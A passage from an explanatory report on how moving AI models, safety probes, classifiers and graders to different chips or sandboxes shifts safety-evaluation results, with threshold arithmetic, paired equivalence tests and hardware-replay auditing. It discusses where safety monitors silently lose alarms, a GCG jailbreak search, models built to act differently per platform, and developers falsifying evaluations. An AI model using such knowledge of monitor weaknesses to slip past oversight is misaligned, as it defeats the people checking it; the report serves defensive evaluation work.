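The software that judges a model's answers usually runs on an accelerator too, so changing the chip can alter the judgments as well as the answers.

Developers and evaluators use three kinds of automated judge. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model runs. A text classifier is a separate model that scores a prompt or an answer. A grader is a language model that labels or scores an answer according to written instructions.

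| Judge | If the monitored model moves to another chip | If the judge moves to another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations shift, and so does the score | Usually the same event, because the probe runs alongside the model |
| Text classifier | Prompts get the same score, but answers may have different wording | The same text gets a slightly different score |
| Grader | Some answers change, and their labels may change too | The same answer can get another label if two labels are nearly tied |

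The simplest probes multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the products. For example, activations of 2.00 and 1.00 with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 give a score of 0.700. If another chip returns 2.01 and 1.01, the errors partly cancel and the score is 0.702. If it returns 2.01 and 0.99, the errors add up and the score is 0.708. A real probe has thousands of weights, so random rounding errors mostly cancel, but errors that follow the same pattern as the weights don't.

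### Probe accuracy on a second GPU

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used the probes to steer the model, adding a probe's direction to the activations to push the model toward a behavior.

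Their main measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behavior gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In their paper's appendix, Bajwa and Poesio say they expect AUROC values on a different GPU to stay within their confidence intervals but possibly differ in the last digits. They also expect that steered text may not match word for word. They ran all the experiments on one NVIDIA RTX 5090 and report no run on a second GPU.

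The expectation about AUROC is plausible but easy to meet. On a deception test with only 54 examples, one probe had an AUROC of 0.818 with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.93, so a fall of 0.1 would still count as agreement. The interval reflects uncertainty from the limited set of examples. Two GPUs would score the same examples, so their AUROCs should differ by much less than the interval allows.

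They also expect the choice of layer to stay the same. For deception, layers 12 and 13 of the model tied with an AUROC of 1.000 in cross-validation, and their rule picks the earlier layer. If rounding on another GPU reversed the order of even one pair of scores at layer 12, the rule would pick layer 13. Detection would be almost as accurate, but the new probe's scores would not be comparable with the old one's.

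*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) tested its method on a CPU and an NVIDIA P100, an older GPU without BF16 hardware. The method translates the activations at the end of a prompt into the words the model is inclined to produce, then counts those related to safety. The table gives the AUROC for using this count to separate 313 harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones, for the four small chat models in the main study.

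| Model | CPU, FP32 | P100, FP32 | P100, FP16 | P100, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.581 ± 0.109 | 0.544 | 0.497 | 0.665 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.467 ± 0.038 | 0.373 | 0.454 | 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.564 ± 0.032 | 0.558 | 0.543 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.790 ± 0.018 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.740 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across random seeds. Mosafer concludes that the device has only a second-order effect in models of at least 0.5 billion parameters. The results for the two Qwen models support this, with changes of 0.006 and 0.013 in FP32. The change for the 360M model was 0.094, more than two standard deviations.

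The test can't establish how a deployed monitor would behave on another chip. The text describes the seeds as matched, but the table's caption lists seeds 10 and 11 for the GPU and the study's main set for the CPU, so some of each difference between the GPU and CPU results may come from the seeds. The protocol also refits the method for every run, while a deployed probe stays fixed when the model moves to new hardware. Refitting could hide a shift that would cause errors in a fixed probe.

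No one appears to have published a test of a probe on GPUs from two vendors, and direct tests of text classifiers on different chips are hard to find.

### Fixed probes after quantization

Quantization offers indirect evidence, since it usually disturbs activations more than a change of chip does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe. They then quantized the models without retraining the probes. With AUROC scaled so that 100 is perfect, the 3B model's probes lost 3.6 points with 4-bit weights and 2.3 with 8-bit weights. The 7B model's probes lost at most 0.3 points.

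Most of the 3B model's loss came from one of the six monitored layers. The loss nearly vanished when the probe used the similarity between each prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, combining all six layers. Fine-tuning the models to refuse harmful requests did more damage than quantization, lowering the standard probes' scores by 4.8 to 9.8 points.

Other studies found similar results. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fixed monitors rarely go stale after quantization but often do after fine-tuning, and *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that its probes were largely robust to the level of quantization. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), an activation-based measure of safety training drifted by at most 4.4% between FP16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The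 4-bit version scored 5.42 for harmful content, well above the passing mark of 3.5, but a model that scored 3.6 could fail after the same drift.

### An alarm threshold of 0.90

Monitors in products have to turn a score into a decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. They choose each threshold on a validation set by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Their test sets cover changes in the input, such as long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, but not changes in hardware.

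Suppose a monitor reads a million messages a day and flags every score above 0.90, and moving it to another chip shifts each score by up to 0.001. On a typical day, 2,000 messages (0.2%) score within 0.001 of the threshold. Only the decisions on those messages can change, so the two chips agree on at least 99.8% of messages.

Alarms are rare, however. Suppose the monitor normally flags 0.5% of messages, or 5,000 a day. A drop of 0.001 in every score would remove 1,000 of those alarms, a fifth of the total. If scores move in both directions, 1,000 alarms could disappear while 1,000 new ones appear. The daily count would stay at 5,000, so someone who watched only the count would miss the change.

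Overall accuracy can improve even when the monitor misses more harmful messages. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages are harmful, and the 1,000 lost alarms consist of 200 correct alarms and 800 false ones. The monitor now misses an additional fifth of all harmful messages. But 800 decisions have become correct and only 200 have become wrong, so accuracy rises by 0.06 percentage points.

AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score falls by 0.001, the AUROC stays the same. A probe with a respectable AUROC can also detect poorly at a strict threshold. The best high-stakes probe that Bajwa and Poesio tested on real conversations had an AUROC of 0.774, but it caught only 5.1% of high-stakes conversations when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the others.

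A shift of 0.001 may be too optimistic for a text classifier that runs in BF16. Some of these classifiers are language models whose score is the probability of the token "unsafe" against "safe". When the gap between the two tokens' logits changes slightly, the probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, which is 0.09 times at a score of 0.90. The following estimate uses the median shifts between NVIDIA GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured, and assumes that scores near the line are evenly spread:

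- In BF16, a shift of 0.063 nats moves the score by about 0.006. About 11,000 of the million messages lie that close to the line.
- With LayerCast, a shift of 0.000018 nats moves the score by less than 0.000002. Only about three messages lie that close.

A classifier's own shifts could be larger or smaller. If the software rounds the final score to BF16, one rounding step can also decide whether the alarm goes off, because BF16 has no values between 0.8984 and 0.9023.

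How a probe combines tokens may also affect its sensitivity to rounding errors. Kramár and colleagues compare probes that average over all the tokens in a prompt with probes that use the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. Averaging over 100 tokens would shrink independent rounding errors about tenfold, while a maximum keeps the full error of the token it selects. But the maximum works better on long prompts, where an average can dilute a short harmful passage, so reducing rounding error is a poor reason to switch to averaging.

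### Recalibrating on each platform

When a monitor moves to a new platform, the developer can check the threshold as follows:

1. Save a fixed set of prompts and answers, and score all of them on both platforms. Fresh answers would mix changes in the monitored model's wording with changes in the monitor. For a probe, the monitored model reads the saved text without generating anything.
2. Store the scores in FP32 and compare them text by text, especially near the threshold.
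3. On the new platform, choose the threshold that gives the same false-alarm rate on harmless texts as before.
4. On a separate set of texts, check how many harmful ones the monitor catches at the new threshold.

Step 3 requires a lot of harmless text. Bajwa and Poesio give no detection rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 negative examples, because a single false alarm would exceed 1%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 1,000 texts produce about five false alarms, which is too few to set a threshold precisely, while 100,000 texts produce about 500, with a standard deviation of about 22.

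A new threshold can correct only a shift that affects all scores in the same way. If every score fell by 0.001, lowering the threshold from 0.900 to 0.899 would restore every decision, but no single threshold would restore them all if some scores rose and others fell.

One remedy for scattered shifts is a safety margin. *LatentAudit* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents. When the paper converts the monitor's calculation to a less precise form that outsiders can verify, it lowers the threshold by 0.04, the largest drift observed. In the example above, lowering the threshold to 0.899 would keep every alarm from the old chip but could add up to 2,000 false or borderline alarms a day. The margin would also be too small if real traffic produced a larger shift than the test did.

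A second remedy is to send borderline cases to a better judge. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds, which uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and a language model's verdict in between. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either judge alone, although the error bars were wide. A cascade should also be less sensitive to a change of chip, because a score that crosses a threshold moves the case to the other judge, and the verdict changes only if the two judges disagree.

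### When graders disagree

Bajwa and Poesio used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score steered replies from 1 to 10. They warn that the scores may change on a rerun because Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical outputs even at temperature 0. They averaged 24 replies per setting, so if one reply's score changed from 1 to 10, the average would rise by almost 0.4.

Choosing a different grader can change a result far more than moving the same grader to another chip. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open-weight models on A100s with greedy decoding and used two graders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to label the same answers. The rates at which models refused harmless requests were closely correlated between the two graders (r = 0.990), but the rates at which they produced harmful content were much less so (r = 0.356).

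For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 0.11% with the Llama grader and 1.12% with the Qwen grader. In a test of 500 prompts, switching graders would change about five verdicts, while the batching effect that Kadadekar confirmed by hand would change about one. The 95% interval for the lower figure is only ±0.02 points because it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of grader. The graders disagreed mostly on answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

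One researcher also checked 50 disputed cases and agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. These counts total 88, which is impossible if the graders gave different labels in all 50 cases and the researcher chose one label for each. The researcher may have used broader categories, such as safe and unsafe, in which case many of the disputes were only about the type of safe answer.

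The gap between graders also varies with the model and the attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two widely used graders on 5.27 million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% for specific models, even among models derived from the same Mistral 7B. Switching graders could therefore change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from several graders and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense.

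To separate these errors from the hardware effect, an evaluator can save the answers from both chips and label them all with one grader on one machine. Relabeling them with the same grader on the second chip measures the effect of the grader's platform, and relabeling them with a different grader measures the effect of the choice of grader. Using one grader throughout cancels much of its bias, but the grader may still miss reworded refusals, as in Kadadekar's tests.

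## Deciding whether two platforms agree

A model can produce different text on two chips for most prompts, and an evaluator can still reach the same conclusions. Xu and Chen observed this with a version of Qwen3-1.7B tuned on data about aging (*What Does a Harness Repair?*, 2026). They tested it with multiple-choice questions about people's age and survival, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K. They ran the tests on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, then repeated them on an RTX PRO 6000 with the same requests, greedy decoding and vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

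The tokens differed between the two GPUs in 57.6% of 36,080 calls on the main test questions and in 58.2% of 18,015 calls on a second set. Accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point for any combination of benchmark and settings. Xu and Chen had set rules in advance for turning scores into verdicts, such as whether one setting is "not meaningfully worse" than another. They recomputed nine of the model's 19 main verdicts from the second GPU's outputs, and all nine stayed the same.

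The result covers one small model on two GPUs of the same architecture, and no safety tests. The verdicts were also hard to change, because the rules used a margin of five points, five times the largest difference between the GPUs. Two of the nine verdicts were that a method for preventing cut-off answers could not help much, because almost none of the model's answers reached the length limit. A model that scores close to a safety threshold would be a harder test of whether two platforms agree.

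The text differed even though the GPUs shared an architecture and used batch-invariant kernels. NVIDIA guarantees identical bits only when the GPUs also have the same number of cores, according to the documentation quoted in the first section. After a shutdown forced Xu and Chen to move to another RTX PRO 6000, they reran 900 calls for each of three models, and every token matched.

Another comparison in their paper shows that many answers can change while the score barely does. The untuned Qwen3-1.7B answered the same 799 MMLU-Pro questions on both types of GPU. It scored 39.2% on the RTX 5090 and 38.4% on the RTX PRO 6000, a difference of six questions. But its chosen answer differed on 20.3% of the questions, including 7.8% where it was right on one GPU and wrong on the other. These rates imply that it got 34 questions right only on the RTX 5090 and 28 right only on the RTX PRO 6000, while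 another 100 changed from one wrong or unreadable answer to another. Xu and Chen didn't confirm that the GPU was the cause. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, ran on an RTX 5090 both times and gave the same answer to every question.

### Comparing verdicts prompt by prompt

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 1,000 harmful prompts on each of two chips, and a grader labels each answer safe or unsafe.

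| | Safe on chip B | Unsafe on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on chip A | 890 | 12 |
| Unsafe on chip A | 8 | 90 |

The unsafe rate is 9.8% on chip A and 10.2% on chip B, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. To find the uncertainty, let *b* be the number of prompts that flip to unsafe, *c* the number that flip to safe, and *n* the total:

- Difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = 4 / 1,000 = 0.4 points
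- Standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √19.984 / 1,000 = 0.45 points

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about ±0.9 points. It runs from −0.5 to +1.3.

An evaluator who treated the two runs as independent would get a much wider interval. At an unsafe rate of about 10%, each run has a standard error of 0.95 points, so the interval for the difference is about ±2.6 points. This interval includes uncertainty about whether one chip got harder prompts, even though both got the same ones. In the paired comparison, the 980 prompts with unchanged labels add none of that uncertainty. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 9,000 prompts per chip to match the paired comparison's precision.

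The paired calculation requires the label for every prompt on both chips. Two laboratories that publish only their totals can't use it, even if they ran the same test.

A computer can also estimate the interval by resampling. It draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. Each prompt keeps both of its labels. Xu and Chen repeated this 50,000 times for each comparison. They kept questions about the same people together because answers to related questions are not independent. In a safety test, five jailbreak versions of one harmful request should stay together for the same reason.

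Public jailbreak datasets usually contain only 100 to 500 prompts, according to Beyer and colleagues. They calculate that if a model complies with 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its compliance rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval describes how the model might do on new prompts of the same kind and is far too wide to describe the difference between two chips on the same 150 prompts.

Even a paired comparison can miss rare flips if the dataset is small. If no verdict flips in *n* prompts, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 prompts and 0.6% for 500. A 100-prompt test would usually show no flips if the true rate were 0.16%, the rate Kadadekar confirmed for batching.

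Some attacks make pairing harder because they build their prompts by testing the target model. One, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. When Beyer and colleagues used GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, small differences in setup changed its success rate. It succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended chat template, 85% with Hugging Face's version, and 71% with Meta's template and the model running in INT8. An evaluator who reran such an attack on a second chip would get different prompts as well as different answers.

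Replaying attack prompts found on chip A on chip B keeps the comparison paired. However, it may make chip B look slightly safer, because the search that found the prompts adapted them to chip A's arithmetic. Repeating the test with prompts from a search on chip B would reveal this bias.

### Choosing a margin

In the example, 12 prompts flipped to unsafe and 8 to safe. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would happen about half the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

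The two chips pass an equivalence test if the whole interval, from −0.5 to +1.3 points, lies inside the chosen margin. They pass with a margin of two points but fail with a margin of one, because chip B could be as much as 1.3 points worse. The same data can show no significant difference and still fail to show equivalence, because an interval can include zero and extend beyond the margin. Here, failing at one point means only that 1,000 prompts were too few to establish whether the chips agree that closely.

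Many statisticians use a 90% interval for this test, which limits the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. In the example, that interval runs from −0.3 to +1.1 points, so the result is the same.

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many prompts the test needs. Xu and Chen planned their study using the fact that the standard error is at most √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of the *n* prompts whose verdict changes. If 2% of verdicts change, a test of 1,000 prompts with a one-point margin would pass only about one time in five, even if the chips had the same unsafe rate. About 2,100 prompts would raise this chance to 80%.

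Testing several categories of harm requires more prompts, because each extra test adds a chance of a false result and evaluators usually widen every interval to compensate. Xu and Chen estimated that one of their comparisons, with 527 questions and a five-point margin, had a 52% chance of succeeding if the two settings were equally accurate. Correcting for 13 comparisons reduced that chance to 19%.

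The margin should be smaller than the distance between the first chip's score and the developer's limit. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted the chips in the example to pass could set it at two points.

Sometimes only a change toward unsafe behavior matters. A non-inferiority test, which Xu and Chen used for several of their verdicts, checks only whether the unsafe end of the interval stays within the margin. If the example were reversed, with 8 flips to unsafe and 12 to safe, the interval would run from −1.3 to +0.5 points. Chip B would pass a one-point non-inferiority test but fail a one-point equivalence test. The non-inferiority test would miss a model that had become safer only by refusing more harmless requests, so those refusals need a separate check.

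### The 99% rule in MLPerf

Chip vendors already work with an agreed tolerance. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast different systems run the same AI models. A vendor could make its system faster by computing less accurately, so the benchmark also sets a minimum accuracy.

MLCommons requires closed-division submissions, which all run the same model, to reach 99% of an FP8 reference's score for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The score combines exact matches on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with tests of generated code. For Llama 3.1 405B, the target is 99% of an FP16 reference's score, which also includes ROUGE-L, a measure of how much the wording of a summary overlaps with a reference answer. Version 6.0 added a DeepSeek-R1 test with stricter speed requirements but kept the existing accuracy metrics (MLCommons, 2026).

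The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that all three major chipmakers, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, submitted results in that round, though often for different models and system sizes. Submitters can use their own number formats if they meet the accuracy target. AMD, for example, ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit MXFP4 weights on its MI355X. A co-chair of the benchmark's working group told AIwire (2025) that systems using much less precise formats still met the targets.

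If the reference scores 80%, a submission needs at least 79.2%. The rule compares each system with the reference instead of with the other systems, so one chip could pass with 79.3% and another with 81%. It is closer to a non-inferiority test than to an equivalence test because it sets no upper limit. It uses the measured score without a confidence interval, so a system near the threshold can pass or fail by chance.

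The rule is practical for comparing speed, but it doesn't suit rare unsafe outputs. The table shows what would happen if an evaluator required the share of safe answers to reach 99% of the reference.

| Unsafe rate of the reference | Highest unsafe rate that passes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 1.1 times |
| 1% | 1.99% | 2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 times |

The rule allows a larger relative increase in unsafe answers when they are rarer. Applying the 1% tolerance to the unsafe rate instead would be far too strict. With 10 unsafe answers in 1,000, the limit would be 10.1, so a single extra unsafe answer would exceed it.

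Quality metrics can miss changes in safety. ROUGE-L would hardly change if one dangerous sentence appeared in a long summary. In the quantization tests described earlier, some models lost most of their refusals while their quality scores stayed about the same. A chip that meets an accuracy target therefore still needs a separate safety test. Anthropic's evaluations also missed faults that users had noticed.

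A better rule for rare outputs would set an absolute margin on the difference in unsafe rates and require the whole confidence interval to fit inside it. But if 0.5% of verdicts flip and the margin is 0.2 points, an evaluator needs about 13,000 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that two chips with equal unsafe rates agree.

### Repeatable answers and repeated sampling

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't aim for identical answers at all, because a language model defines a probability distribution over many possible answers and a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. The paper reports that tests with one deterministic answer systematically underestimate risk, because rare jailbreaks and toxic outputs appear only when evaluators sample many answers and vary the prompts. It adds that determinism makes an exploit work reliably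 once an attacker has found it.

Greedy decoding can hide rare outputs. Suppose a model that samples at random refuses a request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it may refuse every time, which gives a measured risk of zero. With 100 sampled answers, the chance of seeing at least one compliant answer is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. If users send a million such requests to the model with random sampling, about 10,000 will get a compliant answer.

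But this is an argument against relying on greedy decoding, not against deterministic kernels. An evaluator can use these kernels to sample at random and still reproduce the answers later, as in SGLang's deterministic mode.

Rounding differences are also a poor substitute for sampling. If the first token determines whether the model complies, and the refusing token has a probability of 99% and the complying token 1%, their log-probabilities differ by 4.6 nats. This is more than 70 times the median BF16 shift between GPUs that Cooper and colleagues measured. Repeatedly running the prompt on ordinary kernels without sampling would almost never produce the compliant answer.

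Joshi and colleagues partly accept this. They separate deliberate sampling from numerical variation and acknowledge that bitwise identical outputs are valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. But they prefer to aim for "distributional reproducibility", which means that the frequencies of different answers stay the same across seeds, batches and hardware. A comparison of two chips can use both repeatability, to investigate a particular answer, and repeated sampling, to estimate how often that kind of answer occurs.

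With repeated sampling, the comparison works as follows:

1. Run every prompt several times on each chip, for example ten, alternating between the chips so that a software update or a busy hour doesn't affect only one of them.
2. For each prompt, subtract the share of unsafe answers on chip A from the share on chip B. With 3 unsafe answers out of 10 on chip A and 5 on chip B, the difference is +0.2.
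3. Average these differences over all the prompts. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The equivalence test then works as before.
4. Compare how often two runs disagree on the same chip with how often they disagree across chips.

The last step can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If two runs disagree on 4% of prompts whether they use the same chip or different chips, changing the chip adds no visible variation. If runs on different chips disagree on 7%, changing the chip is altering the verdicts on particular prompts, even if the unsafe rates match. The same-chip rate is needed as a baseline because, as Larsen found, refusals can vary between runs even at temperature 0.

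These methods estimate typical behavior on the tested prompts. Researchers have built models to behave differently depending on the platform, so average agreement does not limit how much two platforms can differ in the worst case.

### Sandboxes in agent tests

An agent test depends on more hardware than the accelerator. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own processors and memory, where it can install software and write and run programs. An evaluator who moves a test to another provider may change the sandbox as well as the accelerator.

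Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the sandbox affects results. The company ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves on a command line, under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power and stopped the sandbox as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no limit.

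| | Strict limit | Three times the recommended resources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Success rate compared with the strict limit | baseline | no significant change | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway, so the score hardly changed. With more than three times the recommended amount, the agent could solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and if the memory limit is tight, the sandbox runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

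The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company advises readers to be skeptical of differences between models below three points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Anthropic measured coding ability, but the same problem could affect tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system. A sandbox that runs out of memory makes the agent look less capable and therefore safer. Evaluators should count infrastructure errors separately from real failures. Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which the sandbox stops it, then checking that scores at the two levels are about the same.

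Agent scores also vary a lot between runs on the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two sets of agent software. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs on identical hardware could differ by four points. An evaluator would need about 18 full runs on each platform to get an interval of ±1 point for the difference between them, although pairing the results by task could reduce that.

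Missing tasks can also bias the comparison. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. Leaving out 23 problems makes the full score uncertain by up to 4.6 percentage points. If a task can't run on one platform, the evaluator should exclude it from the paired comparison on both and report how many tasks were excluded.

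A time limit in the sandbox can make an agent's score depend on the accelerator's speed. If an agent has an hour to finish a task, a slower chip gives it fewer steps, and its score may fall even if every token it writes is the same. Batch-invariant kernels could have the same effect because they slow the model down. Limiting steps or tokens instead of time would remove much of this difference.

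## Checking another party's evaluation on different hardware

Suppose a developer gives an auditor the prompts, model answers, and labels from a safety evaluation, along with a description of the model and its settings. The auditor reruns a sample on other chips, and some answers don't match. Rounding differences between the chips could explain this. So could an honest mistake in the setup, such as using a quantized copy that the developer mistook for the original. The developer could also have falsified the report by testing a more cautious model or rewriting some of the answers.

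Comparing the output texts alone can't show whether a mismatch comes from the hardware or from a setup error. Cooper and colleagues often got different tokens from different NVIDIA GPUs in BF16, even though every setup was correct. Setup errors are also common. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite a test by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2. In that test, some hosting companies' versions of the model matched only 61% to 72% of a reference version's behavior when calling tools.

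The auditor can learn more by replaying the recorded answers than by generating new ones. In a replay, the model reads the prompt and the recorded answer together, and the auditor checks how probable each recorded token was. The two texts can't drift apart, because the model always sees the recorded one. A replay also handles tokens three to five times as fast as generation, because the model processes them in parallel. The three explanations should then leave different traces:

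| Explanation | Expected result of a replay |
|---|---|
| Rounding | A few mismatched tokens, nearly all where the top candidates were almost tied |
| Different setup or model | Differences larger than rounding in most answers |
| Rewritten answers | Very improbable tokens in particular answers, and only rounding in the rest |

A replay can't show intent, because a developer who used the wrong model by accident would leave the same trace as one who did so on purpose.

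### How consistent each setup is

The method works only if the differences between honest runs on different hardware are predictable. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this on dozens of setups, motivated by the problem of monitoring data centers under an international AI agreement. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* (December 2025) reported the first results, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (June 2026) gave a fuller account.

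Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs and ran vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library without enabling a deterministic mode. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, in number formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers. When the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and the way the model was split across GPUs stayed the same, repeated runs almost always gave bit-for-bit identical results.

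The exceptions came from some kernels that unpack quantized weights. Qwen3-8B gave different results on repeated runs when vLLM unpacked its GPTQ weights with an older kernel, in which GPU cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. With vLLM's Marlin kernel, the same weights gave identical results every time. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied between runs, and Cankaya traced this to how the software unpacked the model's 4-bit weights.

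In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed a 1,134-token prompt ten times in FP16 on each of seven NVIDIA products. The ten runs on each product were identical. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. For every other pair of products, the model's internal values differed by a distance of 0.450 to 0.576. The paper describes these as differences between architectures, but the A100 and A40, which NVIDIA sells as Ampere chips, differed by 0.496. An auditor therefore needs the GPU model used in the original evaluation, or one that a test has shown to be equivalent.

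An auditor with a matching GPU could detect a change in the attention algorithm, the quantization method, the number of GPUs that share each layer, or the batch size during generation. A new CUDA version was detectable only if it changed the kernels. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, while results from 11.8 and 12.1 differed. Giving each GPU a different set of whole layers was also undetectable, because the GPUs only pass results along and don't sum them.

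The December summary lists batch size as undetectable when the model processes a prompt. The later paper limits this to prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because results for shorter prompts still depended on batch size. Most refusal tests use much shorter prompts, so their records would need to include the batch size.

### When the auditor has a different GPU

Moving to another GPU hides some of these changes. To find out how many, Cankaya measured the distance between results from two GPUs with the same settings, then the distance when the settings also changed. If the second distance is ten times the first, the change is easy to detect. A ratio near 1 means that the difference between the GPUs hides it. The table gives the ratios between an A100 and an H100 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

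| Changed setting | Ratio when reading text | Ratio when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention algorithm | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same 4-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer (1, 2 or 4) | 0.90 | not reported |

This is a fairly good result for a safety audit. The choice of 4-bit format, which greatly changed refusal rates in some of Kadadekar's tests, is easy to detect. Batch size is almost undetectable, but Kadadekar found that it rarely changed verdicts.

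Even on matching hardware, a replay can miss a difference in batch size. When Cankaya recomputed generated text in a single pass on an A100, the batch size used during generation was no longer detectable (a ratio of 0.98), because the single pass uses different kernels from generation, which hides the batch's effect. To check the exact bits, the auditor has to repeat the original steps one token at a time, in batches of the same size.

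Pape and colleagues already advise reporting most of what Cankaya says the developer must record for this check, such as the GPU model, exact weights and software versions. The main addition is the batch size, which is one whole number per step. If the engine mixes new prompts and half-finished answers in one batch, the developer must also record which is which and how long each one is. The auditor needs the sampling settings as well.

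### Emulating a GPU on an ordinary processor

An auditor without the right GPU can imitate its arithmetic in software. *Hawkeye*, which researchers at Stanford University and Pearl Research Labs presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, does this for the matrix units in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs.

The researchers first had to find out the order in which each unit adds numbers. One matrix instruction adds 16 products to a running total. They set a subset of these numbers to huge values that canceled out to zero and kept the others tiny. Then they ran the instruction again with the subset set to zero. If the unit adds the subset together before anything else, the huge values cancel before any tiny number is added, and both runs give the same bits. Otherwise, a tiny number is added to a huge one and loses its digits.

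The A100's tensor core adds the first eight products to the running total, truncates the result, and then adds the other eight. The H100's adds all 16 to the total at once and keeps one more bit.

The resulting program matched the real GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, but it is slow. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds, depending on the emulated GPU and number format. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about that much arithmetic for 8.6 tokens, so emulating an A100 in BF16 would take about six seconds per token. A test with 500 prompts, at 500 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, would take about 18 days, even without counting attention.

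Imitating the matrix unit is also not enough by itself. *Hawkeye* gives an example in which an A100 and an L40S return 0.0020 and 0 for the same short sum. This difference may come from the kernels, since the paper also reports that the two GPUs' matrix units have the same structure, and they always agreed in the TF32 tests by Cooper and colleagues. *Hawkeye* doesn't reproduce the choice of kernel, the attention step or a complete model, and it leaves other vendors' chips to future work.

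Cankaya's emulator covers more of the calculation. It combines similar models of the matrix units with three further parts:

- a catalog of the kernels that NVIDIA's library picks for each matrix shape
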